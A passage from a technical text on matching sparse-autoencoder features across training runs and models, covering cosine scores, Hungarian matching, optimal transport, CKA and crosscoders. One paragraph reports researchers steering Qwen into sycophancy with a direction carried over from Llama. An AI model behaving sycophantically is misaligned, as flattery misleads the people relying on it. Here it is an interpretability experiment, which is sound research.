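Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three scores for a latent j in one SAE and a latent k in another:

```
decoder similarity    s_dec = d_j · d_k
co-activation         ρ     = avg(h_j h_k) / √( avg(h_j²) avg(h_k²) )
causal similarity     s_out = avg(e_j · e_k) / √( avg‖e_j‖² avg‖e_k‖² )

                      e_j = F(a − h_j d_j) − F(a)
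```

Here d_j is the latent's unit-length decoder direction, and h_j is its activation. F is the rest of the model, which turns the activation vector a into an output, and avg is an average over inputs. The vector e_j is the change in the output when we remove the latent's contribution, h_j d_j.

All three scores are cosines, so none of them depends on a latent's overall strength. Decoder similarity compares two directions, co-activation compares two lists of activations, and causal similarity compares two lists of output changes.

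The compiled `frac_prevs` model shows why the choice matters. After the first MLP layer, an SAE tends to merge `is_x` and `tokens:x` into one latent that points halfway between them. The scores for this latent are:

| The merged latent compared with | Decoder similarity | Co-activation | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| `tokens:x` | 0.71 | 1 | undefined |

Nothing later uses `tokens:x`, so removing it has no effect and the formula for causal similarity divides zero by zero. The merged latent's direction and activations are consistent with either variable, so only its effect on the output identifies it as `is_x`.

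### How far the scores can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues use constructions like the two below to prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every activation is a single direction multiplied by a positive strength z. A dictionary could use one latent when z is at most 2 and another, with the same direction, when z is above 2. Together the two latents rebuild every activation exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together. The opposite case is `is_x` and `tokens:x`, which are at right angles but always active together.

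An experiment on trained SAEs supports the same point. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied SAEs for two image models, kept the decoder directions, and shuffled the encoder rows that determine when each latent is active. Every latent then had a decoder similarity of 1 with its copy. Li tested 640 pairs by removing the latent and its copy in turn, and the two removals did not have nearly the same effect in any pair.

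Co-activation also has a weakness. Its formula doesn't subtract each latent's average, so it can be high even when one latent carries no information about the other. On the input x, a, c, x, for example, the constant `one` and the variable `frac_prevs` have a co-activation of 0.92, although `one` carries no information about the fraction. Ordinary correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first. It is undefined for `one`, which is reasonable because `one` never changes.

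Causal similarity is related to the other two scores when the rest of the model is linear, with the same matrix J for every input. Removing latent j then changes the output by −h_j J d_j, and the score splits into two factors:

```
s_out = ρ · cos(J d_j, J d_k)
```

Causal similarity can't be larger than co-activation in this case. If one latent detects "x" at odd positions and another detects it at even positions, they may have the same effect whenever they are active, but they score 0 because they are never active on the same input.

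The other factor compares the directions after J has acted on them, and J can greatly change the angle between them. Suppose u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and two latents have directions proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. Their decoder similarity is 0.98. If the output of the later layers depends on v but not on u, the latents push the output in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is −ρ. A transformer's later layers are not linear, so for real models the factorisation is approximate and works best when the removed contributions are small.

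### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its highest-scoring counterpart in the other SAE and accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues used this nearest-neighbour rule with a decoder similarity threshold of 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on the rule by calling a latent stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has no match in any of them, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

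Averaging the best scores gives the mean best cosine, which Korznikov and colleagues used to measure how well dictionaries recovered known neurons. Very different distributions can have the same mean. A mean of 0.6 could come from a dictionary in which half the latents have perfect counterparts and the rest score 0.2, or from one in which every latent scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the match rate would be 50% for the first dictionary and 0% for the second.

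Under both of these rules, several latents can share a partner. A one-to-one matching forbids this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total score. Suppose two latents in one SAE have these similarities to two in another:

```
         k1     k2
j1      0.90   0.80
j2      0.85   0.10
```

k1 is the nearest neighbour of both j1 and j2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs j1 with k2 and j2 with k1, for a total score of 1.65, because pairing j1 with k1 would leave j2 with a score of 0.10 and reduce the total to 1.00. A latent's match can therefore depend on the scores of other latents.

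Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the one-to-one matching into a score for two whole dictionaries:

```
MCC = (1/n) · max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |cos(d_j, d_k)|
```

Here n is the number of latents in the smaller dictionary. The absolute value lets a direction match its opposite, which is questionable for SAEs. An SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so latents with opposite directions always push the activation vector in opposite ways.

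SAEs can score low against each other even when they have recovered the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. On average, the best-matching latents had a cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can closely match the same feature, and the best match differs between runs. When the SAEs had 80 latents for 800 features, they scored 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 against each other, so in that case low agreement did accompany poor recovery.

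Under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, two latents are the same feature only if the Hungarian algorithm, run separately on decoder and encoder directions, pairs them both times with a cosine of at least 0.7. The cosine requirement is necessary because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the two runs can agree on a partner even when the best one available is a poor match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best cosine, the share of latents above 0.7 and the share that meets the stricter rule, which makes it easier to see what a single figure leaves out.

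When the SAEs are the same size, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching pick out nearly the same latents, with an overlap of 97.8% in the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues. But neither rule can represent a latent that corresponds partly to one counterpart and partly to another.

### Optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues allow such divided matches by treating each SAE's latents as piles of mass and looking for the cheapest way to move one set of piles onto the other. This is an optimal transport problem. A latent's mass is its share of the SAE's activation energy, which is the average of h_j² divided by the sum of these averages over all latents. Call the shares a_j in one SAE and b_k in the other. The solution is a table P, where P_jk is the mass that moves from j to k:

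```
choose P to minimise   Σ P_jk c_jk + ε · KL(P ‖ a b)
cost                   c_jk = 2(1 − ρ_jk)
subject to             row j of P adds up to a_j
                       column k of P adds up to b_k
```

The cost is 0 for latents with perfect co-activation and 2 for latents that are never active together. The KL term penalises a plan for departing from an even spread, in which every latent divides its mass among all counterparts in proportion to their masses. This term makes the solution unique and quick to compute, and the experimenter sets its strength, ε. If two SAEs have the same number of latents, all latents have equal mass and ε is zero, the lowest cost equals that of the Hungarian pairing.

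*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. It computes a transport distance between each pair of latents, but still matches each latent with only the nearest one.

### A split latent

Suppose a latent in one SAE detects "x", while another SAE divides the work between a latent for "x" early in a text and one for "x" later on. All three have the same direction. The early latent carries 75% of the original latent's energy and the late one 25%. In a clean split like this, the co-activation of the original with each part is the square root of the part's share:

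```
early part:  √0.75 = 0.866
late part:   √0.25 = 0.5
```

A co-activation threshold of 0.7 matches the original latent only to the early part, so the late part seems to have no counterpart. A threshold on decoder similarity accepts both parts, since their directions are identical, but doesn't show that each accounts for only part of the original's activity. One-to-one matching by co-activation assigns the original to the early part and either leaves the late part unmatched or forces it onto an unrelated latent. Transport moves 75% of the original's mass to the early part and 25% to the late part.

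The total transport cost is less informative than the fractions. For this perfect split it is 0.75 × 0.268 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45, although the two SAEs represent the same information. A high cost can therefore mean that two dictionaries contain different features or that they divide the same features differently.

### An absorbed feature

The earlier example of absorption was a mathematics latent that is silent on algebra. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for the two subjects, and both are active with equal strength on algebra texts, which account for 25% of the mathematics latent's energy. In another SAE, one latent covers mathematics outside algebra and a combined latent covers algebra texts, with a direction halfway between those for mathematics and algebra. The co-activations are:

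| | Mathematics outside algebra | Combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Algebra | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching both pair the mathematics latent with the latent for mathematics outside algebra, and the algebra latent with the combined latent. Both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, whether similarity is measured by co-activation or by direction. Both matches therefore look successful, and someone who relied on them would not know that the mathematics latent no longer activates on algebra.

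With a very small ε, transport moves 75% of the mathematics latent's mass to mathematics outside algebra and 25% to the combined latent. The split "x" latent's mass divides in the same fractions, so we have to distinguish the two cases by where the receiving latents get their mass. The late "x" latent receives all of its mass from the original, while the combined latent receives half from mathematics and half from algebra.

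These fractions are exact only because each example considers a few latents in isolation. In a complete SAE, the same mass could go to thousands of other latents. The fractions also depend on the score used to compute the cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case of absorption in which the general and specific latents have opposite effects on the output. In that case, basing the cost on causal similarity changes the optimal plan.

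### Two latents for "mom" and "dad"

They applied the method to five SAEs with 64 latents each, trained with different seeds on one layer of TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. One latent in each of two SAEs was most active on "mom", "my" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass.

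The receiving latent's share of its SAE's energy is about 1.8 times the smaller latent's share of its own, so nearly all of the smaller latent fits into the larger one, but almost half of the larger one corresponds to something else. A nearest-neighbour rule might well report a match in both directions. Suvorikova and colleagues add that even a high fraction doesn't show that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

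ε limits how precisely we can interpret such numbers. If we compare an SAE with itself, all the mass should stay on the same latents. In TinyStories-1M, 99.8% does when ε is 0.10, as in the example, but only 69% does when ε is 0.30. For SAEs with 3,072 latents on Pythia-160M, only 29% does even when ε is 0.10. A fraction of 30% between two different Pythia SAEs could therefore be about as high as the method allows, and reporting it without also comparing an SAE with itself would be misleading.

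Energy weighting also determines which latents most affect the total cost. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 6 to 11 latents out of thousands accounted for about half of the energy, and many of them were active on punctuation and common function words. A program variable with small or rare activations would have little effect on the cost, however important it was to the output.

### Removing a latent through its match

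If two latents are the same feature, a researcher who removes one from the model should get the same result by removing the other. Li tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder directions to find their matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If δ is the change in the model's output after removing the original latent, and δ′ the change after removing its match, the error is

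```
error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²
```

where the sums run over images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Unlike causal similarity, this measure takes strength into account. A match that changes the output in the right direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Setting | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
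|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but in the DINOv2 layer 6 setting, 41% of the pairs with cosines that high still failed. The wide range of pass rates is hard to attribute to one cause, because the layer 6 SAEs were also larger than the layer 11 SAEs and had more latents active at a time (552 compared with 76). Nobody has yet shown that the rates would be similar in language models.

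Li also derived a version of the error that needs no later layers. It compares only what the two latents add to the activations:

```
layer error = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ
```

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ the co-activation, and r the size of the match's activations relative to the original's. For a given pair, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For this error to be at most 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.866. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 can't meet that standard even if they are always active together. Li separately fitted a rule that uses the pairs' cosines to predict which would pass, and it required a decoder similarity of 0.96.

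The result can depend on which SAE one starts from, as it does for the split "x" latent. Starting from the original latent and removing the early part instead leaves 25% of the original's energy in place, so the layer error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. Starting from the early part and removing the original instead gives an error of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, and the pair fails.

To check whether splits explained the failures, Li replaced a latent with several latents from the other SAE. Adding together at most eight of them raised the number of passes in the DINOv2 layer 11 setting only from 1,790 to 1,795, and a weighted sum of all the other SAE's latents raised it to 1,852. Most failures in this experiment therefore can't be clean splits, because adding the parts together would have repaired a clean split.

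The layer error predicted the result of the full test well, with mistakes on at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, and in the slowest setting it added about a hundredth as much time per pair as the full test. But it can be wrong in both directions. One DINOv2 pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement remained on a new set of images. In `frac_prevs`, replacing `is_x` with the merged latent gives a layer error of 1 because the merged latent also removes `tokens:x`, but an output error of 0 because nothing uses `tokens:x`. Whether a latent plays the role of a program variable depends on the effect on the output.

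### Where to put the threshold

EleutherAI chose the usual threshold of 0.7 for Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia-160M SAEs because it excluded more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder directions were matched to different partners. This was a sensible criterion for those SAEs, but 0.7 may not separate real matches from false ones elsewhere.

A threshold of 0.7 also means different things for different scores. A cosine of 0.7 between two directions is an angle of about 46 degrees, and about half of the squared length of one direction is orthogonal to the other. When a latent splits cleanly, a co-activation of 0.7 with one of the parts means that the part carries 49% of the latent's energy. A latent that splits into three equal parts has a co-activation of 0.58 with each of them, so it has no partner at this threshold, even though the other SAE represents everything that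 the latent represents.

With nearest-neighbour matching and a threshold of 0.7, 1.1% of latents in the TinyStories-1M SAEs had a counterpart by decoder similarity, but 29% to 31% had one by co-activation. Peng and colleagues found the opposite for Google's embedding model, where more latents persisted by direction than by activation. A match rate means little unless the researcher says which score it comes from, and giving the rate at several thresholds is better than giving it at one.

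### Which inputs to use

On a string of only "x"s, `one`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` all equal 1 at every position, so their co-activations are all 1. Comparing latents with program variables requires inputs on which the variables differ, and random strings may not include enough of these if the variables differ only in rare cases.

Changing the evaluation texts can change which latents match, even when the SAEs stay fixed and the average transport cost barely changes. Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about families with stories about animals. The average transport cost between TinyStories-1M SAEs was only 2.6% higher for the family stories, but the fractions of mass that moved between particular latents differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. For larger models, they found no clear difference in total cost after allowing for variation between seeds, but 55 to 73 of the 120 fractions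 still changed.

Rare texts are a particular problem because a sample can miss them entirely. In one simulation, a type of document that made up 0.5% of the population had a large effect on the true result. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no document of this type, and each of those 145 gave confidence intervals that missed at least one true value.

Decoder similarity depends on the texts used to train the SAEs, though not on the evaluation texts. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, changing only the seed within each pair. When the training text came from the model itself, 29% of latents matched between seeds, compared with 13% when the text was a collection of instructions and answers.

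### How many matches to expect by chance

Nearest-neighbour matching picks the best of many candidates, so some scores will be high by chance. But in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a cosine near 0.7 almost never occurs by chance.

In compressed Tracr models, however, a latent can easily match a variable by chance. Six dimensions are enough for `frac_prevs`, and in six dimensions a random direction has a 4% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with a given variable's direction. An SAE with 100 random latents would have a 98% chance of containing at least one that does. Finding a match for every variable would therefore be no evidence that training had recovered anything. One-to-one matching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because there are still far more latents than variables.

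The baseline should therefore repeat the whole search with a dictionary that couldn't have learned the features. Li did this with SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed the removal test. Li also shuffled the matches among the sampled latents of the trained SAEs, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed either. Shuffling shows how often two arbitrary trained latents have the same effect, but on its own it is too easy a test for a nearest-neighbour rule, because shuffled pairs aren't chosen by searching through thousands of candidates.

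Transport costs need reference points too. With ε at 0.30, the average cost between SAEs for TinyStories-1M on the animal stories was about 1.03, on a scale from 0 to 2. But the cost between an SAE and itself was about 0.38, entirely because of the penalty that spreads mass out. Shuffling one SAE's activations across inputs and recomputing the cost would give the other end of the usable range. Without both reference points, it is unclear whether 1.03 means that two dictionaries are fairly similar or barely related.

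## Matching features between models of different width

Scores that compare directions work only if both directions lie in the same space. A latent in the compiled `frac_prevs` model has a direction of 14 numbers and a latent in an eight-dimensional model has one of eight, so the two have no dot product. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would allow a dot product, but its value would depend on the arbitrary choice of axes in the smaller model. Dot products between two separately trained models of equal width are arbitrary for the same reason. Matching features between such models therefore requires something they share other than coordinates.

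### Carrying a direction through W

For a compiled model and its compressed version, the compression matrix W is a known map between the two spaces. It takes a direction d_A in the compiled model to W d_A in the compressed one, where a researcher can compare it with a latent's direction d_B:

```
similarity = (W d_A) · d_B / ( ‖W d_A‖ ‖d_B‖ )
```

If d_A is the axis of a program variable, W d_A is that variable's column of W.

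The cosine does not depend on the length of W d_A, so the length is worth reporting as well. If compression has dropped `tokens:a`, its column might have a length of only 0.02, but dividing by that length still gives a unit vector, just as it would for a feature the model kept.

W also changes the angles between variables. In the compiled model, `is_x` and `tokens:x` are at right angles. Suppose their columns in W both have a squared length of 0.8 and their dot product is 0.4, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A latent that recovers `is_x` perfectly also scores 0.5 against `tokens:x`, so a researcher should judge a latent's score for one variable against its scores for the others.

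Even a known map can miss a variable whose code has changed, as apparently happened to `target_pos` when Lindner and colleagues compressed `sort_unique`.

### Correlating units on the same text

Separately trained models have no W, but they can process the same inputs. Each unit then has a list of activations, one for every token, and the lists are equally long whatever the models' widths. If u is a unit in one model and v a unit in the other, their correlation is

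```
r = avg[ (u − avg u)(v − avg v) ] / (σ_u σ_v)
```

where σ is the standard deviation. The co-activation score of Suvorikova and colleagues would also work across models, since it uses only activations, though they define it for two SAEs on one model.

The lists line up only if both models divide the text into the same tokens. For models that don't, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, read both token sequences in parallel. They extend whichever window of tokens covers less text until both windows cover the same words, and then pair the models' activations.

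Correlated inputs are a harder problem. Suppose one model has a unit for `is_x`, and the other has a unit for `frac_prevs` but none for `is_x`. On random strings of five letters from the four-letter alphabet, these two units have a correlation of 0.68, because the current token counts towards the fraction. They always agree at the first position, but their correlation is only 0.45 at the fifth.

The best match for `is_x` could be a unit that represents something else, with a correlation just under the usual threshold of 0.7. Matching in both directions would reveal the mistake if the first model is the compiled one. The unit in the second model has a correlation of 0.68 with `is_x` but 1 with `frac_prevs`, so its best match is `frac_prevs`. If the first model is trained, this check is less reliable, because the model's dictionary may lack the unit's true counterpart.

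Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAE latents between models of different widths, including Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) with Pythia-160M (768), and Gemma 2 2B (2,304) with Gemma 2 9B (3,584). They paired each latent in one SAE with its most correlated latent in the other. The researchers then removed the many pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, as well as pairs whose strongest examples had no keyword in common and cases where several latents shared a partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

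They then tested whether the remaining pairs had a similar arrangement in the two spaces. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of one SAE's decoder coordinates that correlate across the pairs with weighted sums of the other's. For one pair of middle layers in the two Gemma 2 models, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

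These results are good evidence of shared structure among the latents that remained after filtering, but they don't establish that each pair is a real match. In some layers the pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The samples were small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. Two latents that each fire on only two tokens, and share one of them, have a correlation of about 0.5. Each latent had 16,384 possible partners, so some pairs could have correlated this strongly by chance.

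Some of the missing 80% is due to the SAEs, since SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also learn many different latents, and some is due to the filters. The 20% therefore doesn't mean that the models share a fifth of their features.

### Comparing whole spaces

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two spaces without matching any units. For each model, one makes a table K of the dot products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation. The table has a row and a column for every input, so its size doesn't depend on the model's width. In the linear version that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use, the score is the cosine between the two tables:

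```
CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √( Σ K_A(i,j)² · Σ K_B(i,j)² )
```

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. A score of 1 means the two models place the inputs at the same distances from one another, apart from an overall change of scale.

Rotating one model's space leaves K unchanged, so CKA gives no information about which units in two models match. A model and a rotated copy of it have a CKA of 1 even if no unit in one resembles any single unit in the other.

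A high CKA score doesn't even show that both models hold the same variables. Deleting the `frac_prevs` dimension from the compiled `frac_prevs` model's activations after the second attention layer removes the program's answer. But on random five-letter strings, leaving out the opening marker, the CKA between the activations with and without that dimension is 0.99, because the dimension accounts for too little of the variance to affect the score much.

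CKA can also be low when two models store exactly the same information. For example, if all six places in a sorted list are equally common, a model that stores a number's place as a one-hot code over six dimensions and a model that stores it as a single number have a CKA of only 0.45.

Width causes a further difficulty. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated activations have a positive CKA, which grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. By a rough calculation, two sets of independent random activations with 1,024 dimensions each, measured on 1,024 inputs, score about 0.5. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores, τ, as the new zero:

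```
calibrated score = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )
```

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had found that more capable models have more similar representations, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. The highest CKA across layers had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration, but only 0.45 after it. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of how many nearest neighbours an input has in common in the two models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models' representations converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

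Shi and colleagues dispute the part about distances. They show that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the level expected by chance differs between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's own activations, without comparing any two models. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether large models converge in their overall geometry.

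There is also a less discouraging explanation of why width raises CKA. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suppose that every model represents an input by the same short list of attributes, but with its own directions and strengths:

```
activation = (model's own directions) × (shared attributes × model's own strengths) + noise
```

Directions can interfere less in a wider space, which makes the shared attributes clearer. In support of this, SAE directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, while the raw activations were not. The SAEs' sparse codes also often agreed better across models than the activations they came from. On this account, models share which features are active and differ only in the features' directions.

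### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder builds that assumption into its training. It learns a single list of latents for two models, and gives each latent one activation but two decoder directions. In the notation of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, adapted here to models A and B, the reconstructions and the original loss are

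```
ĥ_A = Σ_j f_j d_j^A + b_A
ĥ_B = Σ_j f_j d_j^B + b_B
L   = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j ( ‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖ )
```

The encoder computes the activations f_j from both models' activations together. The directions d_j^A and d_j^B can have different numbers of entries, so differences in width cause no trouble, and no separate matching step is necessary. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the directions don't have length 1. Their relative length indicates how much each model uses the latent:

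```
R_j = ‖d_j^A‖ / ( ‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖ )
```

A value near 1/2 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests a feature that only one model has.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the paired directions correspond in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. Its cosine with any latent was at most 0.38. They took the shared latents closest to this direction and averaged their Qwen directions, weighting each latent by its similarity to the Llama direction. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

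A universal SAE gives each model its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces a code, and every decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code. The dictionary can therefore be used on one model at a time, whereas a crosscoder takes activations from all of them.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, compared these methods on four language models with about a billion parameters each. Three have 2,048 dimensions and the fourth, Gemma 3, has 1,152. Their own method also has an encoder and a decoder for each model. In half of the training steps the models jointly choose which 128 of the 32,768 latents to use, and in the other half one model chooses alone. Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations, and also do so from every other model's code. The explained variance was:

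| Dictionary | Average of four models | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, one model choosing | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE therefore explains about 97% as much variance as separate SAEs do. The correlation of its latents' activations across models was also 1.8 times that of separate SAEs matched afterwards. For a typical latent, 31.5 of the 50 positions with the strongest activations were the same in all four models, compared with 13.5 for the matched SAEs.

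Part of this agreement comes from the encoders' training objective. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations cut the overlap from 20 positions to 10 and the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The language models were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the encoders. An encoder can learn to extract the same quantity from every model even if some of the models don't use it.

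Measures of the latents' function support this caution. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent's activation and its effect on the output fit its role in each model. Between pairs of models, the activation scores correlated at 0.52 and the effect scores at 0.48. Descriptions written for one model usually carried over to the others, but the researchers call the functional agreement only partial.

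*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps every model into a common space, then trains one ordinary SAE there. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained for the four models it was trained on, and 11% for OLMo, which it was not trained on. These figures can be compared with one another because they were all measured in the common space, but they don't include anything lost in the mapping.

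### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder loss can make a shared feature appear to belong to only one model. Minder and colleagues found two ways this happens, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the weaker model's direction. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to model A's activations and one of length 0.2 to model B's whenever it is active. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a reconstructed length c to minimise the squared error plus the penalty:

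```
(true length − c)² + λ c       best c = max( true length − λ/2, 0 )
```

With λ = 0.5, the best length is 0.75 in model A and 0 in model B. R is then 1, so the feature looks exclusive to A, although B has it too.

Latent decoupling can occur even when the feature is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty for each unit of activation. Two latents, one used only by A and the other only by B, add the same amount. The loss is therefore the same either way, so training may produce two apparently exclusive latents instead of a shared one.

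To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they measured how much of the base model's activations it could explain. They attributed the error to shrinkage if the latent helped explain the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, and to decoupling if it explained the part that other latents had already reconstructed. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents showed at least one of the two errors.

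A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of active latents, instead of penalising their lengths, largely avoided both problems. It has no penalty to shrink a weak direction, and two latents for one feature would use up two of the available places. The relative lengths also predicted the latents' effects, which they did not do with the original loss. The researchers tested this by adding latents' contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. The more one-sided half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over nine early tokens of the reply, and the other half closed 6%.

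Their test uses the chat model's direction unchanged in the base model's space. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models of different widths. For those, one would first have to fit a direction for the latent in the second model's space, for example by regressing that model's activations on f_j.

Small samples can also make features look exclusive to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, some SharedSAE latents seemed to serve only one of the four models. When Ognev and colleagues looked at 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those latents still seemed to serve one model, 36% served several, and the rest were too rare to classify.

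Crosscoders are also biased the other way, towards shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps only one. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89, well short of 1. They therefore reserved some latents for each model, so that the other model's decoder couldn't use them. On artificial data with 102 exclusive features among 2,048, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

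For two models with different architectures, the lengths may not fall into clear groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It counted 18,940 latents as shared because their relative lengths fell in a middle range, but found no clean division between shared latents and those exclusive to each model.

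A relative length near 1/2 can also occur when the two models represent different but correlated variables. Suppose one latent follows `frac_prevs` exactly in model A, while model B represents only `is_x` and the dictionary has no latent for `is_x`. On random five-letter strings, the direction that best predicts B's activations from this latent lies along `is_x` and has length 1. R is therefore exactly 1/2, even though the latent leaves 54% of the variance of `is_x` unexplained and B never computes the fraction. Each model's reconstruction error would reveal the mismatch.

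### Eight thousand sparse neurons in a thousand dense ones

None of these studies starts with a list of known units and looks for them in a narrower language model. Korznikov and colleagues come closest. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to take the same inputs as an 8,192-neuron sparse layer in their Sparse Transformer and reproduce its outputs, which it did with a normalised error of 0.078.

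To trace a sparse neuron t_i into the dense layer, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over the inputs on which t_i is active. They then divided the averages by their total, and did the same in the other direction:

```
a(s_j | t_i)  proportional to  average of s_j when t_i is active
b(t_i | s_j)  proportional to  average of t_i when s_j is active
```

About 20 dense neurons account for 80% of a sparse neuron's total mass, while about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of a dense neuron's. One dense neuron, for example, combined a sparse neuron for body parts after "own", one for verbs after "they", and two that respond to "together" and "upon".

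Most of the difference between 20 and 150 follows from the widths of the two layers, though Korznikov and colleagues see it as the expected sign of superposition. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons has links to 20 dense ones, there are 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. In both directions, the mass is concentrated on about 2% of the neurons in the other layer. This concentration is more informative than the difference, since a random baseline did not show the same pattern.

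The correct description here is a table of shares, such as a or b, or an optimal transport plan with a cost based on activations. One-to-one matching would be wrong because it could pair at most 1,024 of the sparse neurons, leaving the other 7,168 without a partner even though the dense layer reproduces most of what they do. Matching each sparse neuron to its nearest dense neuron would also mislead, because the 20 main partners hold on average only 4% of the mass each.

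The averages also exaggerate some links. Up to seven other sparse neurons are active alongside t_i, so dense neurons that respond to those others count towards t_i's mass. This affects the paper's finding that sparse neurons which often occur together map to similar sets of dense neurons. Two sparse neurons that were active on exactly the same inputs would have identical averages whatever the dense layer did.

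The weights provide a more independent check. Both layers read from and write to the same 256-dimensional residual stream, so the researchers could compare weight vectors directly, despite the different numbers of neurons. For each dense neuron, they predicted its weights by averaging the sparse neurons' weights in the proportions given by b:

```
predicted w_j = Σ_i b(t_i | s_j) w_i
```

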